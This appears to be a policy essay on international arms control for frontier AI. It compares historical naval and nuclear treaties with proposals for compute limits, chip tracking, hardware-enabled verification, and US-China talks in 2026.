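If *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, and a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch at least 33% of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success is 20%, it has to catch at least 88%. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 60% would also show a rival how to attack, agreement is possible in the slower case but not the faster one. This is a bad sign for AI, because a developer might go from a secret start to a much better model in months.

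Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, but one of their historical cases shows how a third can make the trade-off worse. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have shown France how weak those forces were. France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, and British ministers feared that it would stop believing the promise. A holder of frontier AI could similarly have secrets to keep from its allies as well as its rivals. Inspectors would also tell developers how close their competitors were, and in some models of AI races, developers who know this are less careful.

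### Does every holder have to join?

An agreement can leave out some holders if they are too weak, even together, to undo its members' gains. The members then form a sufficient coalition. Three sets of arms agreements show how large such a coalition had to be and how long it lasted.

In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the five main naval powers agreed to limit their capital ships, the largest warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Five powers cannot all match their rivals' combined strength, so most of them had to accept a visibly inferior position. Japan did so partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific.

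These five were enough because no other country had a comparable fleet, and the Treaty of Versailles already limited Germany's navy. They also needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with aircraft and armies, which the same powers discussed but never limited. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have been convincing, and Britain and the United States did not want them.

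In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to smaller warships, but France and Italy refused to join that part of the agreement. The other three went ahead with a clause that allowed any of them to exceed the limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it. The clause made agreement possible without France and Italy, but it also meant that an outsider's decisions could undo the agreement. The limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936 because a member, Japan, had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty.

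The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but signed a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without the other side's permission. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, was harder to check because the missiles were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It later realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories, and the two sides settled for narrower access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

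Having only two parties did not make these treaties permanent. The Biden administration extended New START for five years in 2021 without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. It broke down mainly because of a quarrel between its two members, but a third power makes it much harder to replace. In 2020 the United States wanted China to join the next agreement, and China refused because its arsenal was so much smaller. A new treaty without China would limit the United States while one of its rivals kept building. If China did join, the three countries would have to agree on what share each should have.

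The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and had every other member promise not to become one. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman combine two explanations of why it worked. Most states joined willingly because they preferred that neither they nor their neighbours have the bomb. The superpowers cooperated to stop the others, which was feasible because so few states still wanted one.

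Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers came to support this after France and China got nuclear weapons and became less obedient allies. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian, disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted stability once each could destroy the other. On either account, two of the five nuclear powers led the effort. France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

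In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power rivalry is already eroding the system. If so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging model for 2026 than its record suggests.

The parties to all three arrangements knew from the start whose participation mattered, and the naval and missile limits covered objects that others could count. An AI agreement could start with two governments, because the United States and China have jurisdiction over all fourteen companies at or near the frontier. But it would also have to deal with models and methods that have already spread to others.

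### How an AI agreement could fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines whether governments that later wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. It describes an agreement that might work and then tries to identify everything that could defeat it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

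The agreement would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices would check that nobody was using them for a forbidden run. They would track new chips from the factory to make sure they all went to these centres. They would also restrict research into ways of training strong models with less compute or on scattered chips. Each state would let the others verify all these measures. People could keep using existing models.

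Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to control than the use of a trained model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while use may take only a handful. A government that came to regret training a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training saves many copies along the way.

| Part of the agreement | What could defeat it | Can governments reverse the damage? |
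|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, sales to many small buyers | With difficulty |
| Tracking new chips | Advanced chip factories in more countries | With difficulty |
| Monitoring data centres | A way to fool the monitors | Yes |
| The compute threshold | Training spread over many small sites | With difficulty |
| The compute threshold | Methods that need less compute | Almost impossible |
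| Limits on research | Scientists who move to states outside the agreement, or AI that does the research | With difficulty |
| Preventing dangerous models | A developer that trains one and releases its weights | Almost impossible |

Several of these failures become more likely as hardware spreads. About 1,600 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could complete a run of 10^25 operations in six months. If sixteen countries each lost track of 100 chips, none could secretly complete that run in six months with its missing chips alone. A group that controlled all the missing chips might, if it could train one model across sixteen sites. Small counting errors in each country can therefore add up to enough chips for a run of this size. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse by reducing the computation needed. Barnett cites estimates of between threefold and sixtyfold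 a year, so after one year, training a model of the same ability in six months would take about 540 chips at the lowest rate and 27 at the highest.

Research is easier to restrict while few people can do it. Barnett thinks the number who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Inspectors could also interview them regularly. Such controls would work much less well if ten countries had leading laboratories, because a researcher who disliked the rules could move to a country that had not signed the agreement. They would hardly work at all if AI could do the research.

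The number of holders matters most for limits on releasing models. Such limits fail if even one developer is able to train a dangerous model and willing to give it away. Thirteen companies could keep their weights private, and a fourteenth could still put a dangerous model on the internet for everyone. By contrast, an agreement can tolerate several small countries with a few hundred untracked chips each.

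Barnett expects any agreement to start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. Agreement gets harder if more countries become important in AI or if fewer of them side clearly with either power. A war between the two powers would make it nearly impossible. He takes some encouragement from the START treaties, in which two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites.

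He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument could justify almost any restriction at any time, since a lack of warning signs never counts against it. But the first steps he proposes are fairly modest. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, fund research on monitoring them, require developers to report dangerous abilities, and exchange information with rivals. These steps would be useful even to a government that never wanted to limit training.

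His advice to rent out computing power instead of selling chips to many small buyers is harder to accept. Renting would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that are easy to monitor, but it would also leave most countries dependent on access that someone else could cut off, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026.

### Whose consent do the chips require?

The best AI chips, the memory they need and the machines used to make them come from a few companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If twenty countries trained frontier models on imported chips, those five could still refuse to sell to any country that would not accept monitoring. The number of states that have to agree on the terms could then be much smaller than the number of holders.

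Control over chips would also make it easier to punish cheating. A supplier can refuse chips to one cheat without threatening anyone who has complied, whereas a country that responds by resuming its own race threatens them too. Refusing chips is also milder than sabotage, so governments might be more willing to do it. But they would still have to act, and NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to respond seriously to treaty violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

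Chip suppliers face three limits. They cannot recall chips they have already sold. China is developing its own chips, and the better these become, the less the other suppliers can achieve without China. The suppliers also have to cooperate. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) finds that fewer countries could get what they needed for a bomb when nuclear suppliers acted as a cartel, and that competition among suppliers speeds up the spread of nuclear weapons. If China began to export good AI chips, it and the United States might each offer easier terms to win customers and allies. A chip export agreement between the two would then be worth more than one signed by many countries that make no chips.

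### Can the chips check themselves?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a small security processor. The processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules, and the case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. In principle, a developer could prove, without showing rivals its code, that it had not run a forbidden training job. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

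Whoever designs the processor, their rivals would suspect a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. One answer is to put two processors in every chip, each designed by a different bloc, and lock the chip if they disagree. Aarne and Petrie think this works best with only two blocs. If each processor adds 5% to the chip's cost, two add 10% and five would add 25%. Each extra processor is also another part that can fail, and the bloc that designed it might be able to shut down everybody's chips by making it disagree with the others.

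Rivals would also worry that devices could be altered at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If *m* devices have been altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^*m*.

| Altered devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This protects well against a secret training run, which takes thousands of chips, but hardly at all against theft, because a single altered device may be enough to copy a model's weights out of the system. Preventing theft would require other safeguards, such as shipping devices to random customers.

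Hardware checks would also take time to arrive. They apply to new chips, so inspectors would have to register or watch the ones people already own. Barnett suggests that if governments did not trust the new devices, they could, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to verify, but extremely expensive because nobody could use the chips.

Even perfect monitoring of chips would measure only computing power. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from any country can repeat, and that no comparable test shows whether an AI system will turn out to be harmful. A compute threshold is therefore a proxy for danger, much as tonnage was for naval power. The naval powers could accept that proxy because larger battleships were usually stronger. But the link between compute and AI ability changes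 every year, so members of an AI agreement would have to renegotiate the threshold repeatedly, which would take longer with more members.

### Talks and proposals in late 2026

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November. They also promised to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. According to the White House, they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

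Such a channel includes the two governments that matter most and could stop an accident or a forged attack from turning into a war, but it sets no limits. Analysts interviewed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk that both countries share but expected them to keep competing.

Pressure for limits has come largely from inside the American companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warned that commercial competition could become a race to the bottom.

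*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for American legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

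Amodei's critics object to his role as much as to his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to the September essay, Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since rules that slow everyone equally tend to preserve the leader's position. But that doesn't mean the rules would fail to reduce risk, and a government could write them without letting Anthropic choose the details.

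The more serious problem is that American law would not bind Chinese developers, who are probably four to eight months behind. If only American companies waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese ones kept up their pace, two such waits would use up a four-month lead, and three or four would use up an eight-month lead. Chinese progress might also slow, to the extent that it depends on copying American models. Even so, a purely American rule could probably last only a few generations of models before the US government came under heavy pressure to drop it.

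| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The US-China channel | Both leading governments | Any limit on AI |
| The July letter | Nobody yet, since it asks for research on tools | Any limit on AI |
| Amodei's legislation | The five American developers, including the three leaders | Nine Chinese developers and everyone with a downloaded model |
| Barnett's agreement | In principle, every state with a large number of chips | Models that people have already downloaded |

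None of these both covers enough holders and limits what they do, but the first and third could be combined. If Washington passed rules like Amodei's and used the new channel to persuade Beijing to adopt similar ones, the two governments' rules would cover all fourteen leading developers. The governments would still need a way to check each other's compliance. The waiting period would be especially hard to verify, because a laboratory could have its newest model work on the next one without using noticeably more chips.

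### The case against restricting access

Some people doubt that governments should try to limit AI at all, partly because limits would also deprive civilians of useful technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, so governments that want to stop an arms race also hesitate to give up something valuable. Coe and Vaynman give an example from the 1930s. The great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but nobody would have accepted that. A ban on large training runs would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because it would stop models meant for medical research as well as those meant for war.

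A second objection is that limits tend to preserve the current holders' advantage. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it considered the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. A country without a frontier developer could object on the same grounds to an AI agreement written by the United States and China. The agreement might also make that country less safe, because a government that can run a strong model on its own computers can look for flaws in its own software without asking permission. A third objection is that controls only delay the spread of AI, as Kahn and Horowitz argue, so the world would bear the burdens of the controls and still face the danger.

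Barnett's plan partly answers the first objection, because people could keep using the models that already exist. They would lose the benefit of later models for as long as the ban lasted. Suppose a year's delay costs the world 1% of a year's output, and a disaster would cost ten years' output. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. An agreement that left out a careless developer might not achieve even that small reduction, and it might raise the risk by holding back careful developers.

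The case against restriction is strongest for models that are already public, because a ban would burden honest users and do little to stop anyone else. It is much weaker for a model that nobody has trained yet and that might help attackers more than defenders. Few governments could make such a model today, so those governments could still prevent one without taking anything away from people who use AI now.
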